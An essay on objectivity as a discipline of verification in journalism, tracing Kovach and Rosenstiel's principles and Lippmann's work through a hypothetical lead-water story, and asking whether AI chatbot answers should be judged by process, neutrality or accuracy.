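# Objectivity as a discipline of verification, in journalism and in AI answers

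## Two meanings of objectivity

Objectivity is a professional ideal of journalism, but journalists use the word for at least two things. In the more familiar sense, a reporter is objective if the story gives both sides and leaves out the reporter's opinions. ASU News' *What is the objective of objectivity?* describes this as one of the earliest lessons in the trade, often learned in a high school newsroom. In the other sense, objectivity is a way of working in which the reporter tests claims against evidence, by steps that other people can inspect, and may well reach a firm conclusion. The best-known modern case for this meaning is *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), by the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel. The distinction has recently become useful for AI as well, because people now ask chatbots disputed questions and need some way to judge the answers.

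A hypothetical dispute shows how much the two senses differ. A mayor says that a new treatment plant has brought the lead in one district's tap water below the legal limit. A residents' group says it has not. Two reporters, Ruiz and Hale, cover the story for rival papers.

Ruiz strongly believes that the mayor has neglected the district for years. She asks the city for its laboratory reports, reads all of them, and finds that samples from the older streets exceeded the limit and that the city left them out of its average. She calls the laboratory to check that she has understood the figures, asks the mayor's office to respond to her finding, prints the reply and links to the reports. Her article concludes that the mayor's claim is false.

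Hale has no view about the mayor or the water. He gets a quotation from the mayor's office and another from the residents' group, gives each the same number of lines, and files the story without opening any of the reports.

People who think of objectivity as a stance will call Hale objective, because his article takes no side and nobody could guess his politics from it. The article could read exactly the same if he secretly detested the mayor. Ruiz is the objective one for people who think of objectivity as a method, because only she did anything that could have shown her to be wrong. If the samples from the older streets had come in under the limit, her method would have required her to print that the mayor was right, against her own inclination. If she had hunted for one bad sample and ignored the rest, she would have been no more objective than a campaigner.

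Hale's article has a *neutral stance*: it expresses no opinion or conclusion and gives each side equal space. It also has a *neutral voice*, the impartial style of writing that signals such a stance, with no first person and no verdicts. A reporter can write in this voice however much or little work she has done, and Ruiz could rewrite her article in it without changing her findings. Kovach and Rosenstiel, in an extract from their book in Harvard's journalism magazine Nieman Reports, write that the voice is often a helpful device but not a fundamental principle of journalism. Without checking behind it, they write, it is "a veneer covering something hollow". They call it deception when reporters choose sources to express their own opinion and then use the neutral voice to make it look impartial.

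Ruiz's work is *verification*. Before publishing, she consulted documents and people in a position to know, and found out whether the claim was true. Kovach and Rosenstiel use *discipline of verification* to mean a consistent and open method of testing information before publication. Their short set of rules for it begins with a ban on adding anything that was not there. They contrast it with a *journalism of assertion*, in which outlets publish claims quickly and leave others to check them. Hale's article is journalism of assertion, despite its polite tone.

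His article also risks *false balance*, presenting a dispute as more even than the evidence makes it. The standard example is climate coverage that gave a handful of dissenters as much room as the overwhelming majority of climate scientists. Hale does not know what the evidence is, so if the laboratory reports had been ambiguous, his two equal quotations might have given readers a fair picture by luck. The philosophical chapter *Is Objective News Possible?* treats pairing an official's statement with an opponent's as one way of trying for a nonpartisan report, but neither the only way nor the best. Alex S. Jones, who directed a Harvard research center on the press, is blunter in *An Argument Why Journalists Should Not Abandon Objectivity*. He defends objectivity as the American standard and for that reason rejects "he-said/she-said" reporting, which lets advocates pretend that the facts are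 in doubt when the weight of the evidence is clear.

Jones also explains why a reporter with opinions especially needs a method. Reporters usually start a story with some notion of what happened, just as scientists usually start an experiment with a hunch. This does no harm as long as they test the hunch against the evidence. On this account, when the evidence points both ways, an objective report says so, because the ambiguity is the finding. Some people who reject the neutral stance also support this idea. The journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones thinks the stance is impossible to achieve and therefore misleading to claim, but the Prindle Institute (2021) reports that she believes journalists must practise "objectivity of method" while they gather facts. She separates that stage from interpretation, where the method is less useful.

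Her division leads to the term *contested question*, which here means a question on which informed people disagree about facts, values or both. Whether the water exceeds the limit is a question of fact, and informed people may stop disagreeing about it once the reports are public. Whether the city should replace pipes before it repairs schools is mostly a question of values. Whether the legal limit is strict enough is a question of both, since it depends on what lead does to children and on how much risk and cost a town should bear. Ruiz's method could settle the first question but only inform the other two.

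### Kovach, Rosenstiel and the committee

Kovach had been Washington bureau chief of the *New York Times* and editor of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, and he had run Harvard's Nieman fellowships for journalists. Rosenstiel, a former newspaper press critic, directed the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a research group. Their book grew out of a meeting at the Harvard Faculty Club in June 1997, where twenty-five editors, broadcasters, authors and teachers met because they thought something had gone badly wrong with their profession. The group became the Committee of Concerned Journalists, with Kovach as chairman. Over the next two years, by Kovach and Rosenstiel's account, it held 21 public forums, which drew 3,000 people and included testimony from more than 300 journalists. University researchers working with the committee interviewed more than a hundred people for three and a half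 hours each, and the committee also ran surveys and studied the content of news reports. The 2001 book drew nine principles from this work. The third is that the essence of journalism is a discipline of verification. Kovach and Rosenstiel added a tenth principle, on the duties of citizens, when they revised the book.

Fairness and balance are missing from the list because the authors found both too vague to serve as principles. They also call it a myth that an independent journalist must be neutral. In its statement of purpose, which The Journalist's Resource reprints, the committee likewise asks for "independence of spirit and mind, rather than neutrality".

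Kovach and Rosenstiel say the book describes what journalists believe and is not an argument. The description is limited by how they collected it. The people who met in 1997 came because they were already worried, and forums and interviews record what journalists say they value, not how newsrooms behave when they are busy.

The book did not end the confusion over the word. In a discussion that McBride (2023) edited for Poynter, a journalism training institute, Rosenstiel counted three meanings: a mind with no point of view, a process for overcoming one's biases, and a style of presentation that sounds neutral. He thought that most of the quarrel was over terminology and that journalists would do better to say "open-minded inquiry" instead. Keith Woods of NPR, the American public radio network, liked the three definitions but thought the problem went beyond terminology. If a reporter accepts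 a story's starting assumption about a community without noticing it, every later step can be logical and the result still wrong. Woods wanted reporters to assume their own ignorance and look for what they do not know. Ruiz has this problem too, since she could check every laboratory report carefully and still not learn which district she had failed to ask about. Rosenstiel granted much of this. He described such failures as failures of method, which is a fair reply if the method covers choosing what to investigate as well as checking it.

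In November 2026, on the podcast that accompanies Columbia Journalism Review's *If objectivity is dead, should journalists care?*, he again defined good journalism as open-minded inquiry resting on verification. His new book, *The Next Journalism*, urges newsrooms to "run toward" AI, though he does not want AI to write the stories. In an article about the book, Columbia Journalism Review's *Should the Press 'Run Toward' AI?* (2026), Jem Bartholomew objected that language models' inaccuracies and faulty citations violate the earlier book's first rule, the obligation to the truth. Meanwhile, about 7 percent of adults, and 15 percent of those under twenty-five, used chatbots as a source of news in 2025, according to Reuters Institute figures in Columbia Journalism Review's *What the Future Looks Like* (2025).

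### How a chatbot produces an answer

For Ruiz, "the process behind the story" means phone calls and documents, but for a chatbot it could mean several things, because chatbots produce answers in several stages.

The core of an AI assistant is a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text by having it predict the next word and adjusting it when it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the statements in this text are not labeled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. The essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a sentence that begins "I went out with my friend Mr." The next word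 has to be a surname, and "Smith" is a sensible guess, but no model can predict who the friend was from that sentence. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as useful. The result is a set of numerical settings that incline the model toward some answers over others, including on political subjects, with no record of where each inclination came from.

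Many chatbots also search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries and sends them to search providers. The user can open a list of the sources that the answer cites. OpenAI cautions that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source and check whether it supports the answer. A citation therefore gives the reader a page to check, but does not show whether the system or anyone else has compared that page with the sentence citing it.

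OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that these models generate text before they respond, which helps them plan, use tools and consider alternatives. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, points out that this is ordinary text, which the model writes to a kind of scratchpad before the final answer, as part of the same response. Users of commercial chatbots seldom see it raw. OpenAI hid it in its first reasoning models, as Willison (2024) recorded at their release in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, notes that developers can request a "reasoning summary" instead, while OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, gives full access to the reasoning. Ronacher presumes that for closed models a simpler model edits the reasoning before anyone reads it.

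The inclinations a chatbot gets from training correspond to Ruiz's opinions in the water story, and on Kovach and Rosenstiel's view they would not disqualify an answer so long as something tests them. Any searching and reading the chatbot does corresponds to her work with the reports, though a chatbot that answers without searching has no documents to point to. The citations and the reasoning summary correspond to what she published about her methods. This comparison is the weakest, because the summary is a separate text about the reasoning and may omit or misstate what actually produced the answer. Like Hale, a chatbot can also find one page for each side, paraphrase both fluently in an even tone, and cite them without checking either.

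### Three standards for an answer

A *neutrality standard* judges an answer by whether it appears to favour a side. Hale passes and Ruiz fails. The standard is practical because a reader can apply it to the words alone, without knowing anything about lead or laboratories. It also appeals on questions of value, where many people would rather not have a company's product push them towards a view.

An *outcome standard* judges an answer by whether it is true. Ruiz passes if the water really is over the limit. Hale is harder to grade, because his quotations are accurate and he makes no claim about the water. OpenAI had the same difficulty in grading models that decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. A newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly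 and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. The older model scores slightly higher on the share of all questions answered correctly, but of the questions each model chose to answer, the newer one got about 46 percent right and the older one about 24 percent. OpenAI proposes to penalise confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty. That fixes the scoring of factual tests, but it still requires an answer key, and on a contested question there may be no key that both sides accept.

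A *process standard* judges an answer by how its evidence was found, tested and disclosed. Ruiz passes and Hale fails, and Ruiz would still pass if the laboratory turned out to have mixed up its bottles. Jack Fuller, a newspaper executive who wrote about the book in Nieman Reports, saw this standard as its main contribution. In his reading, Kovach and Rosenstiel shift attention from truth as an outcome to the process by which people might approximate it. Journalists can then state their conclusions confidently and still hold them open to revision. Fuller cited science as evidence that this works, since scientists are as subjective as anyone, yet their methods have let them manipulate genes and subatomic particles. The example supports him only partly, because people trust scientific methods on the strength of results that can be checked and keep turning out right. Fuller also wanted the book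 to say more about what should replace balance, because people who know they may be wrong owe other views a proper hearing even when they favour one.

The three standards can lead to different judgments of the same answer, as they do for Ruiz and Hale, and training an AI system to satisfy one may make it worse by another. When an AI system answers a contested question, should people judge the answer's truthfulness by the process behind it, its apparent neutrality, or its accuracy?

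## Kovach and Rosenstiel's account of verification

The case for calling a method objective takes up only a few sentences of the book. Kovach and Rosenstiel, in *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, the Nieman Reports extract on the third principle, argue roughly as follows:

1. Journalists have personal and cultural biases, as everyone does.
2. A consistent way of testing information, with an open approach to evidence, can keep those biases from undermining the accuracy of the work.
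3. So the method can be objective, although the journalist cannot.

Hardly anyone disputes that journalists have biases, so the argument depends on whether testing can keep them in check. Kovach and Rosenstiel rely on the method being consistent and open. A consistent reporter checks the claims she likes in the same way as the claims she dislikes, so Ruiz, who distrusts the mayor, has to be as hard on the residents' figures as on the city's. An open reporter shows enough of her evidence for someone who distrusts her to check it. A reporter can be consistent without being open if she follows a fixed routine in private, but then outsiders cannot tell whether the routine works. She can also publish every document she used and still have looked only for documents that suited her. Kovach and Rosenstiel say this method is what objectivity meant when journalists first adopted the word, in the time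 of the columnist Walter Lippmann.

On this view the neutral voice is only a device, so a paper that checks its facts and then states a verdict has broken no principle. The deception behind the "veneer" lies in the choice of sources. A reporter who wants the mayor to lose might call three engineers he knows have always opposed the treatment plant, quote them accurately, and offer no opinion of his own. Every sentence would be true, but readers would take the three for a fair sample of engineers, and he knows they are not. A columnist who called the plant a waste of money would mislead nobody, because readers would know the opinion was the columnist's.

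Kovach and Rosenstiel ask reporters to be independent rather than neutral, meaning that they may hold views but must not owe loyalty to the people or factions they cover. It is harder to say how far reporters may act on those views in public. The 2014 edition of the book includes cases such as that of Linda Greenhouse of the *New York Times*, one of several reporters who got into trouble with their editors around 1989 for taking political stands.

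Rosenstiel restated the argument in 2020, after the reporter Wesley Lowery wrote that American newsrooms had come to aim their neutrality at an imaginary reader they always assumed was white. Rosenstiel agreed with him, but added in a Vox interview, excerpted in Currier's (2020) *How Trump should change the way journalists understand "objectivity"*, that objectivity was never supposed to mean neutrality or balance. He said journalists should write what they can prove, including that one side is lying. This does little to address Lowery's complaint, which is partly about who decides which disputes are worth covering.

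### The five rules

Kovach and Rosenstiel give five rules for the discipline of verification: never add anything that was not there, never deceive the audience, be transparent about your methods and motives, rely on your own original reporting, and exercise humility.

The ban on adding forbids moving an event to another time or place, or merging two people into one, as well as inventing things, according to *Elements Of Journalism* (2015), a student's notes on the chapter. Kovach and Rosenstiel give the example of a television producer who takes a siren recorded during filming and moves it to a different scene for dramatic effect. Both the siren and the scene were real, but viewers see something that did not happen.

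The ban on deceiving the audience goes further, because a writer can mislead with nothing but facts, as the reporter with the three engineers does. It still lets writers tell events out of order, as long as readers can see that the order has changed. Deceiving a *source* is a separate problem, and the book allows it under three conditions. *Principles And Verification Tasks For Journalists And Their Readers* (Steve, 2016), a blogger's summary of the 2007 edition, lists them: the information must be vital enough to the public to justify the deception, there must be no other way to get the story, and the journalist must tell the audience about the deception and explain the reasons.

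To be transparent, a reporter should answer two questions before publication: what does the audience need to know to evaluate the information for itself, and does anything the reporter included or left out need an explanation? The reporter should also admit which obvious questions the story does not answer. A story that says "officials believe" without saying how many officials, or how the reporter reached them, is not transparent, even if the officials do believe it.

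The rule on original reporting is aimed at outlets that repeat each other's work. The writer John McPhee, whom the 2014 edition cites, called this hitchhiking on the credibility of the people who did the work. A cable television correspondent once asked a young assistant when a murder defendant would become eligible for parole on an earlier conviction. The assistant got the answer from the local newspaper, and the correspondent sent her back to ask people at the court. The newspaper may well have been right, but if it was wrong, the network would have repeated the error and made it look like a second confirmation. Steve found the rule hard to follow on his own blog. He wanted to read an Alaskan court decision before writing about it, but he would have had to go to the courthouse and buy a copy. He used a newspaper's account instead and told his readers so. That falls short of original reporting,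 but readers at least knew what they were relying on.

Humility is the vaguest of the five principles. In practice, it means that a reporter must not treat her understanding of events as settled, or assume that she has been fair just because she meant to be.

### Techniques for finding mistakes

The chapter also describes working techniques, many of them from particular newsrooms. In sceptical editing, an editor goes through the draft line by line, asking how the reporter knows each statement, why a reader should believe it and what it assumes. If a draft says that an event may raise questions, the editor asks whether the reporter, a source or a member of the public is raising them. The writer Tom French did something similar alone, ticking each sentence in red pencil once he had double-checked it. David Protess, who worked with students to decide which prisoners' appeals to take up, is the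 book's source for the advice to assume nothing.

Going sentence by sentence catches errors in what the reporter wrote, but not in what she left out. An accuracy checklist covers part of that gap. The version in the 2007 edition includes these questions:

- Does the reporting support the opening of the story?
- Is the background complete?
- Has the reporter identified everyone with a stake in the story and given them a chance to talk?
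- Do the controversial facts have more than one source?
- Are the quotations accurate and in context?

The list also includes the questions of whether the story picks sides and whether some people will like it more than they should. These questions make sense as a way to find judgments that the evidence does not support, even though Kovach and Rosenstiel deny that neutrality is a principle. Ruiz's first article sided against the mayor, but she could justify that by handing her editor the laboratory reports.

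Anonymous sources get their own tests, because readers cannot judge the reliability of a person they know nothing about. Kovach and Rosenstiel passed on several in *Sources*, a record of their talk to new Washington reporters in January 2001. Editors at the *New York Times* asked how direct the source's knowledge was and whether the source had an axe to grind. Deborah Howell, at Newhouse newspapers, did not let her bureau use an anonymous source to give an opinion of another person, or as the first quotation in a story. Rosenstiel added what he and Kovach called the rule of transparency, which requires a reporter who grants anonymity to explain why in the story. If the reason looks ridiculous on the page, the reporter should not grant anonymity. He also suggested that reporters could avoid the problem by finishing the interview, then reading back the quotations they want and asking to use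 them with the speaker's name. He said 98 percent of people agree, which was presumably a guess, but it is easy to see why the method works, since a source who has heard the exact words no longer has to worry about which ones the reporter will pick.

These rules and techniques have changed little. The 2007 and 2014 editions list the same five rules in the same order as the 2001 edition, except that reporters should now be "as transparent as possible" rather than "transparent". The advice on anonymity has become more exact. By 2014 Kovach and Rosenstiel thought it usually obvious why a source wants to stay anonymous, and asked news organisations to explain instead why they agreed. Verification was the longest chapter in the 2007 edition, and it is still a chapter in the fourth and latest, which came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. The publisher describes the new material in that edition as being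 about technology and the changing sources of revenue for news.

### One claim, from tip to print

Suppose that a week after Ruiz's article about the water, a city water department employee calls her. He says that the department's head, Carla Brandt, ordered staff in March to drop the older streets from the lead average so that the treatment plant would look like a success before the mayor's re-election. Ruiz believes him immediately, which is a reason to slow down, given her opinion of the mayor.

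The reporter first writes the opening sentence she expects to publish: "The head of the city's water department hid high lead readings to help the mayor win re-election." The 2014 edition credits this exercise to the political reporter Paul Taylor. If the sentence has hardly changed by the end of the reporting, she has probably just written up what she already thought. Readers learn nothing at this stage.

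Next Ruiz tests the source. The caller was not at the meeting where Brandt gave the order; a colleague told him about it. Brandt also refused him a promotion last year. He could lose his job for talking, which justifies protecting his name but doesn't make his account more credible. She decides to use the call as a lead and not as evidence. Readers of the article will learn that a tip from an employee prompted it, that the paper is withholding his name to protect his job, and that none of its findings rest on his word.

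Ruiz then does her own reporting. She requests the department's March emails from the city under the public-records law and finds one in which Brandt tells two analysts to calculate the average from an attached list of sampling sites. She compares that list with the previous quarter's and finds that nine sites are missing, all on older streets. Laboratory reports show lead above the legal limit at all nine. The caller's colleague, Ana Petrov, confirms the meeting but does not want her name in the paper. She agrees to be named after Ruiz reads back the one sentence the paper would quote, in which Petrov says that Brandt told the analysts to use the new list. Ruiz refuses to guess at Brandt's reasons. She will give readers the email, both lists and Petrov's sentence.

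Ruiz sends her findings to Brandt, who replies that the city is about to replace the pipes at those sites, so the old readings would soon have been irrelevant. Ruiz checks the replacement schedule, which lists five of the nine sites. She will give readers his explanation and the result of her check, which partly supports him. The mayor's office says it knew nothing about the change. Ruiz finds no document that confirms or contradicts this.

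Her editor then takes the sentence that she wrote at the start and goes through it phrase by phrase.

| Ruiz's first wording | The editor's question | What Ruiz can show | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The head of the city's water department" | How do we know it was her? | The email, and Petrov's account | The same words, with Brandt's name |
| "hid" | How do we know she meant to conceal anything? | Only that she shortened the list | "told staff to leave out" |
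| "high lead readings" | High by what measure? | Nine laboratory reports | The number of sites and the legal limit |
| "to help the mayor win re-election" | Who says so? | A second-hand account from a man with a grievance | Nothing about the election, and a statement of what the paper does not know |

The printed version reads:

> The head of the city's water department, Carla Brandt, told staff in March to leave nine sites out of the lead average, according to an email the city released to the Courier. Lead at all nine exceeded the legal limit. Brandt says the city is about to replace the pipes there. The city's schedule lists five of the nine. The Courier found no evidence showing whether the mayor's office knew about the change.

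Ruiz has left out the most exciting part of the tip, the claim about the election. The caller may have been right about it, and following the rules means accepting the risk of omitting something true. A supporter of the mayor could check the remaining claims without trusting Ruiz.

### Verification against assertion

A rival website that took the same call could have posted a story within the hour, headlined "Water chief told staff to hide lead results, insider says". The headline would have been accurate, because an insider did say it. But this is journalism of assertion. It leaves readers to check the claim, and they have no public-records request under way and do not know about the promotion.

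Kovach and Rosenstiel blame the spread of assertion partly on technology and partly on the market for information. In the January 2001 talk, Rosenstiel told the new reporters that more outlets were chasing a fixed number of sources, which made Washington a seller's market. Sources who leaked a story and did not see it within two or three days would call to complain, or take it to someone else who would run it on their terms. A reporter who insists on checking may therefore lose the story to one who does not.

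There is a real argument for publishing first, because errors come out faster when many people can see them. In the extract on truth, Kovach and Rosenstiel describe journalistic truth as something that builds up over time, as the public, newsmakers and journalists respond to the first day's stories. Their example is the case of Abner Louima, whom New York police officers assaulted in 1997. Several outlets followed the columnist Mike McAlary on the story, and many of the reports contained mistakes. This makes it less obvious why Ruiz should wait. Their answer is that journalists first strip out misinformation and self-promotion, and only then does the community react and sort out the rest. This seems right for the water story, because some people who read the headline about the insider will never see a correction, and Brandt would have to live with that. The answer is weaker for a flood or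 a shooting, where an unconfirmed warning may be worth more than a confirmed one that arrives late.

### Objections from journalists in 2001

Nieman Reports' *Essays About 'The Elements of Journalism'* (2001) paired each principle with short essays by working journalists. Olive Talley, a producer at *Dateline NBC*, wrote one of the two on verification. She shared Kovach and Rosenstiel's worry about slipping standards but thought they had little to say to broadcasters. They criticised "docu-drama", a term nobody she knew in television news used. She would have preferred help with ordinary cases, such as whether a producer who gets every fact right crosses into fiction by opening a crime story with close-ups of yellow tape and the sound of sirens recorded elsewhere, without presenting them as the actual crime scene. Kovach and Rosenstiel's rules suggest that the producer should tell viewers,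 since journalists may depart from literal reporting if they say so. But captioning every stock shot is a lot to ask, and Talley was right that the book did not work the problem through.

Her other case was harder. To show how easily people could buy tiger cubs in Texas, she answered a roadside zoo's online advertisement under her real name and visited with a hidden camera, without saying that she worked for NBC. She and the producers and lawyers who reviewed this did not think it was deceptive, though the sellers would surely have disagreed. It meets two of the book's conditions for misleading a source, since viewers learned of the deception when they saw the footage and the dangers of tigers as pets are a matter of public interest. It is less clear whether she had another way to get the story, because the zoo was already advertising the cubs online.

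Michele McLellan of *The Oregonian*, in the other essay on that principle in Kovach and Rosenstiel, would have put humility first among the rules instead of last. She wanted journalists, who assume they are right when they are in a hurry, to assume they were wrong. She described an editor, Amanda Bennett, who practised "prosecutorial editing" and looked especially closely at connecting phrases that imply a motive or a cause. McLellan herself asked reporters to treat her as an editor from Mars and explain how they had gathered the story and what they might have learned from a different source. A mistake about a high-school band member, Julia Carr, stayed with her. The paper ran a photograph of Carr and misspelled her name, even though the photographer had followed the rule on original reporting by asking someone in a position to know, the bandleader, who gave the wrong spelling.

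The two African editors who responded to Kovach and Rosenstiel in the issue wrote about conditions that the book hardly considers. Gwen Lister, who founded *The Namibian*, reported that many people in government did not care whether a story was true and saw critical reporting as disloyalty. The Namibian government had stopped its ministries from advertising in her paper. Verification did not protect her, since nobody was objecting to her accuracy. Mark Chavunduka, editor of *The Zimbabwe Standard*, was tortured for nine days in January 1999 because he would not give the military the names of the army sources who had told his paper about an attempted coup. His essay is about conscience, but it also bears on transparency. The tests for anonymous sources come from Washington, where the typical anonymous source is a press secretary attacking an opponent. For a source like Chavunduka's, explaining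 why the paper agreed to secrecy may itself be dangerous, and the later wording, "as transparent as possible", fits that situation better.

Carol Marin, a CBS News correspondent, accepted most of the principle on conscience but disliked the word, because she feared that it would encourage moralising. She told students that reporters give up some of their rights as citizens. They stop being Democrats or Republicans in public, sign no petitions and raise no money for good causes. This is stricter than any of the five rules. Marin doubted that objectivity is possible, but she still thought that a visible allegiance would lose her the audience's trust.

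The January 2001 talk partly addresses Fuller's complaint that the book has too little about what should replace balance. Rosenstiel told the reporters to be fair to the audience and not to their sources, which rules out counting quotations from each side. He also advised them to list everyone with a stake in a story and ask whether each would learn what they needed from it. This advice is useful when the evidence leans heavily to one side, but it offers little guidance when informed people divide evenly or divide over values.

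Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, liked Kovach and Rosenstiel's idea that news should be comprehensive and in proportion, but wanted a definition that researchers could measure. Verification needs a measurable definition just as much. *Is Objective News Possible?* notes that Kovach and Rosenstiel themselves emphasize the lack of profession-wide rules, and the student's notes on the chapter add that how much proof is enough depends on the situation, and people can argue about it. Ruiz had an email and a named witness, but two careful editors might disagree about whether the email alone would have been enough.

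The remaining difficulty is money. In *A Fine Critique, but What's the Solution?*, a review for the American Journalism Review, Stepp (2001) admired the book but said it had no plan for getting its ideals past owners and Wall Street. Michael Getler, ombudsman of the *Washington Post*, wrote in the Nieman issue that newspapers were cutting staff while also asking reporters to produce work for websites and television, which left less time for reporting. Ruiz's story took a records request, two lists, nine laboratory reports and several interviews to produce five careful sentences.

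### Machines in *The Next Journalism*

In *The Next Journalism* (2026), Rosenstiel proposes ten changes to how the press works. Trusting News, which trains newsrooms, has published a chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, *Putting "The Next Journalism" into practice*, that shows how much of the older account survives. Rosenstiel still wants journalists to show their methods, and complains that a generation after the idea caught on, most newsrooms have taken only small, grudging steps. The chapter on objectivity is titled "The Argument over Objectivity Gets Us Nowhere".

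The new element is a division of labour between journalists, the public and what he calls machines, each with a role the others cannot fill. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he suggests that AI could look for communities a newsroom neglects, pick out politicians' claims that may be false so that journalists can check them, and analyse what audiences need. His most ambitious proposal is a "Civic Internet", in which news organisations would combine streams of public data about local life into one constantly updated resource that people would explore themselves, perhaps through a chatbot. In Ruiz's city, a resident could ask about the lead readings on her street and when the city will replace the pipes, without waiting for a reporter to cover the story.

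Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, told the magazine that she did not understand why journalism should rush towards AI, "particularly in the editorial process". She said that states such as Russia now run information operations aimed at language models, and that the models have ideological biases whose effects are hard to identify. She also asked what would distinguish journalists from anyone else using a model to produce content. Rosenstiel concedes that the systems make things up and have biases, but replies that they keep improving, and that if serious journalists stay away, people without their standards will take over the field. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *The Next Journalism* found his enthusiasm for AI outdated after recent embarrassments over invented content.

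Radsch's objection does not apply equally to all his proposals. An AI system that flags a politician's claim for a journalist to check is like Ruiz's caller. It provides a lead, and a planted falsehood would waste a reporter's time but should not reach print. A hidden slant could still do damage by affecting which politicians' claims the system flags. The chatbot on the Civic Internet is more exposed, because it writes its answer when the resident asks, and no editor checks it before she reads it. Journalists could check the data beforehand and test the system on sample questions, but they could not go over the answer itself with Tom French's pencil. Radsch would limit AI to a newsroom's administrative work, which would rule out both uses.

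## Where the method came from and whether newsrooms follow it

Kovach and Rosenstiel argue that objectivity first meant a method, and that journalists have since forgotten this. If they are right, critics of objectivity have mostly been attacking a corrupted version of it. The evidence comes from the United States in the 1920s, and most of it traces to Walter Lippmann.

### Lippmann's proposal

In *Liberty and the News* (1920), Lippmann complained that American editors came out of the First World War believing that their highest duty was to instruct the public and save civilisation. He thought reporters had confused their work with that of preachers and agitators. He argued that people form their opinions from the news, so a country with unreliable news cannot govern itself, however free its citizens are to speak. Earlier writers on liberty had asked which opinions a government should tolerate.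 Lippmann thought this question was secondary, because false opinions do as well as true ones when nobody knows the facts.

As remedies, Lippmann proposed that newspapers document every article and that the law punish false documentation. He wanted each item to state whether it came from a news agency, a reporter or a press bureau. Publishers who misrepresented someone might have to face their accuser in a "court of honor", which could order a correction and decide how prominently to print it, though he suspected such courts would be a nuisance. He also wanted independent institutes to keep records of what government departments did, so that a reporter covering a public-health service could compare its death rates with its spending instead of relying on gossip.

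Reporters would need training too, and Lippmann told them to take scientists as their model. A good reporter gives a statement no more credit than it deserves and has a sense of what is probable. Lippmann suggested that readers who cannot check a reporter's facts can at least see whether he knows that he saw only part of the event.

Lippmann's example of an untrained reporter was a man from a leading news agency at the Paris peace conference of 1919. Central Europe seemed to be falling apart, but every day the man asked only whether the German fleet, which the British were holding at Scapa Flow in Scotland, would be sunk in the North Sea. In the end he could not wait any longer and reported that it would. German crews sank the fleet soon afterwards, so his report passes if judged by its outcome. Lippmann still used him to show what was wrong with the trade, because he had no evidence for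 the claim and had missed everything else. Lippmann estimated that a million American adults learned all they ever knew about the conference from this man.

Most of this fits Kovach and Rosenstiel's reading, but Lippmann's most quoted phrase, "unity of method, rather than of aim", fits less well than it seems to. Writers on journalism often treat the phrase as advice to reporters, as Porlezza (2019) does in the research review *Accuracy in Journalism*. In the book, it appears in an essay on liberty, where Lippmann describes how citizens with opposed aims can live together if they share a way of settling facts.

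Besides method, Lippmann wanted independence from reporters. A reporter "ought not to be serving a cause, no matter how good", he wrote, and should not care whose interests a story harms. This does not require a neutral stance, because a reporter without a cause can still conclude that a minister lied. It is close to the independence from factions that Kovach and Rosenstiel ask for, but it could also support Carol Marin's view that reporters should sign no petitions. Lippmann did not follow the principle himself. According to openDemocracy's *Walter Lippmann and American journalism today*, he was deeply involved in politics while he wrote as a disinterested observer, and he never saw a contradiction.

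### Lippmann and Merz test the *New York Times*

In August 1920 the *New Republic*, a liberal weekly that Lippmann had helped to found, printed a 42-page supplement called *A Test of the News*. Lippmann wrote it with Charles Merz, who later ran the editorial page of the *New York Times*. They examined more than 3,000 articles about the Russian Revolution in over 1,000 issues of the *Times*, from March 1917 to March 1920. They chose the *Times* because it was influential, had the means to investigate and published a good index, and the revolution because it aroused the passions that make objective reporting hardest.

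To call the coverage inaccurate, they needed to know what had happened in Russia, and much of that was still in dispute. Using their own opinions as the yardstick would have proved nothing, and official statements were part of what they were testing. So they relied on a few large events that nobody disputed by 1920:

- The Russian army's offensive of July 1917 failed.
- The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in November 1917.
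- The new government made a separate peace with Germany in March 1918.
- The campaigns of the "White" generals against the Bolsheviks failed.
- The Soviet government still existed in March 1920.

They divided the three years into seven periods, identified the main tendency of the news in each, and asked whether it had prepared readers for what came next or misled them.

The *Times* had misled its readers on nearly every essential point. In 1917 its coverage was optimistic about Russia's part in the war. After the separate peace it turned to disappointment and then to arguments for sending in Allied troops, and later it treated the White generals as saviours. Between November 1917 and March 1920 the paper reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik regime was close to collapse, an average of about three times a month. One such report might have been reasonable on the evidence of the day,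 but a newspaper that prints dozens has stopped asking why the earlier ones were wrong. The *Times* also reported events and atrocities that never happened.

Nearly all the errors leaned towards what the editors and the State Department hoped for or feared, whereas careless errors would have fallen on both sides. Lippmann and Merz called the coverage "a case of seeing not what was, but what men wished to see". They blamed reliance on officials and anonymous semi-official sources, correspondents without the expertise for the job, and an editorial policy that coloured headlines and emphasis, but they accused nobody of lying. They held that quoting a minister correctly did not excuse a reporter, because a minister's statement on a vital matter calls for an independent investigation.

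Lippmann and Merz exposed failures of process by judging the coverage against the outcome, which they could do because they waited until the outcome was clear. Readers in 1918 could not. Their study covers a single newspaper, so it cannot show whether a paper that followed Lippmann's advice would have done better. They also had opinions about Russia and published in an opinion magazine. By their own principles this does not count against them, because anyone can recount the reports of collapse in old issues of the *Times*.

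### When journalists began to say "objective"

Richard Streckfuss's *Objectivity In Journalism* (1990) tested the claim about the word's first meaning by searching for the word in early sources. Journalists writing in trade magazines from the 1890s into the new century called good reporting "unbiased" or "uncolored", never "objective". The American Society of Newspaper Editors was founded in 1923, but its proceedings show that the word did not come up in sessions about fairness and balance until 1928. The word was also missing from the ethics codes of 19 news organisations in a 1925 book and from three of the four 1920s reporting textbooks Streckfuss checked.

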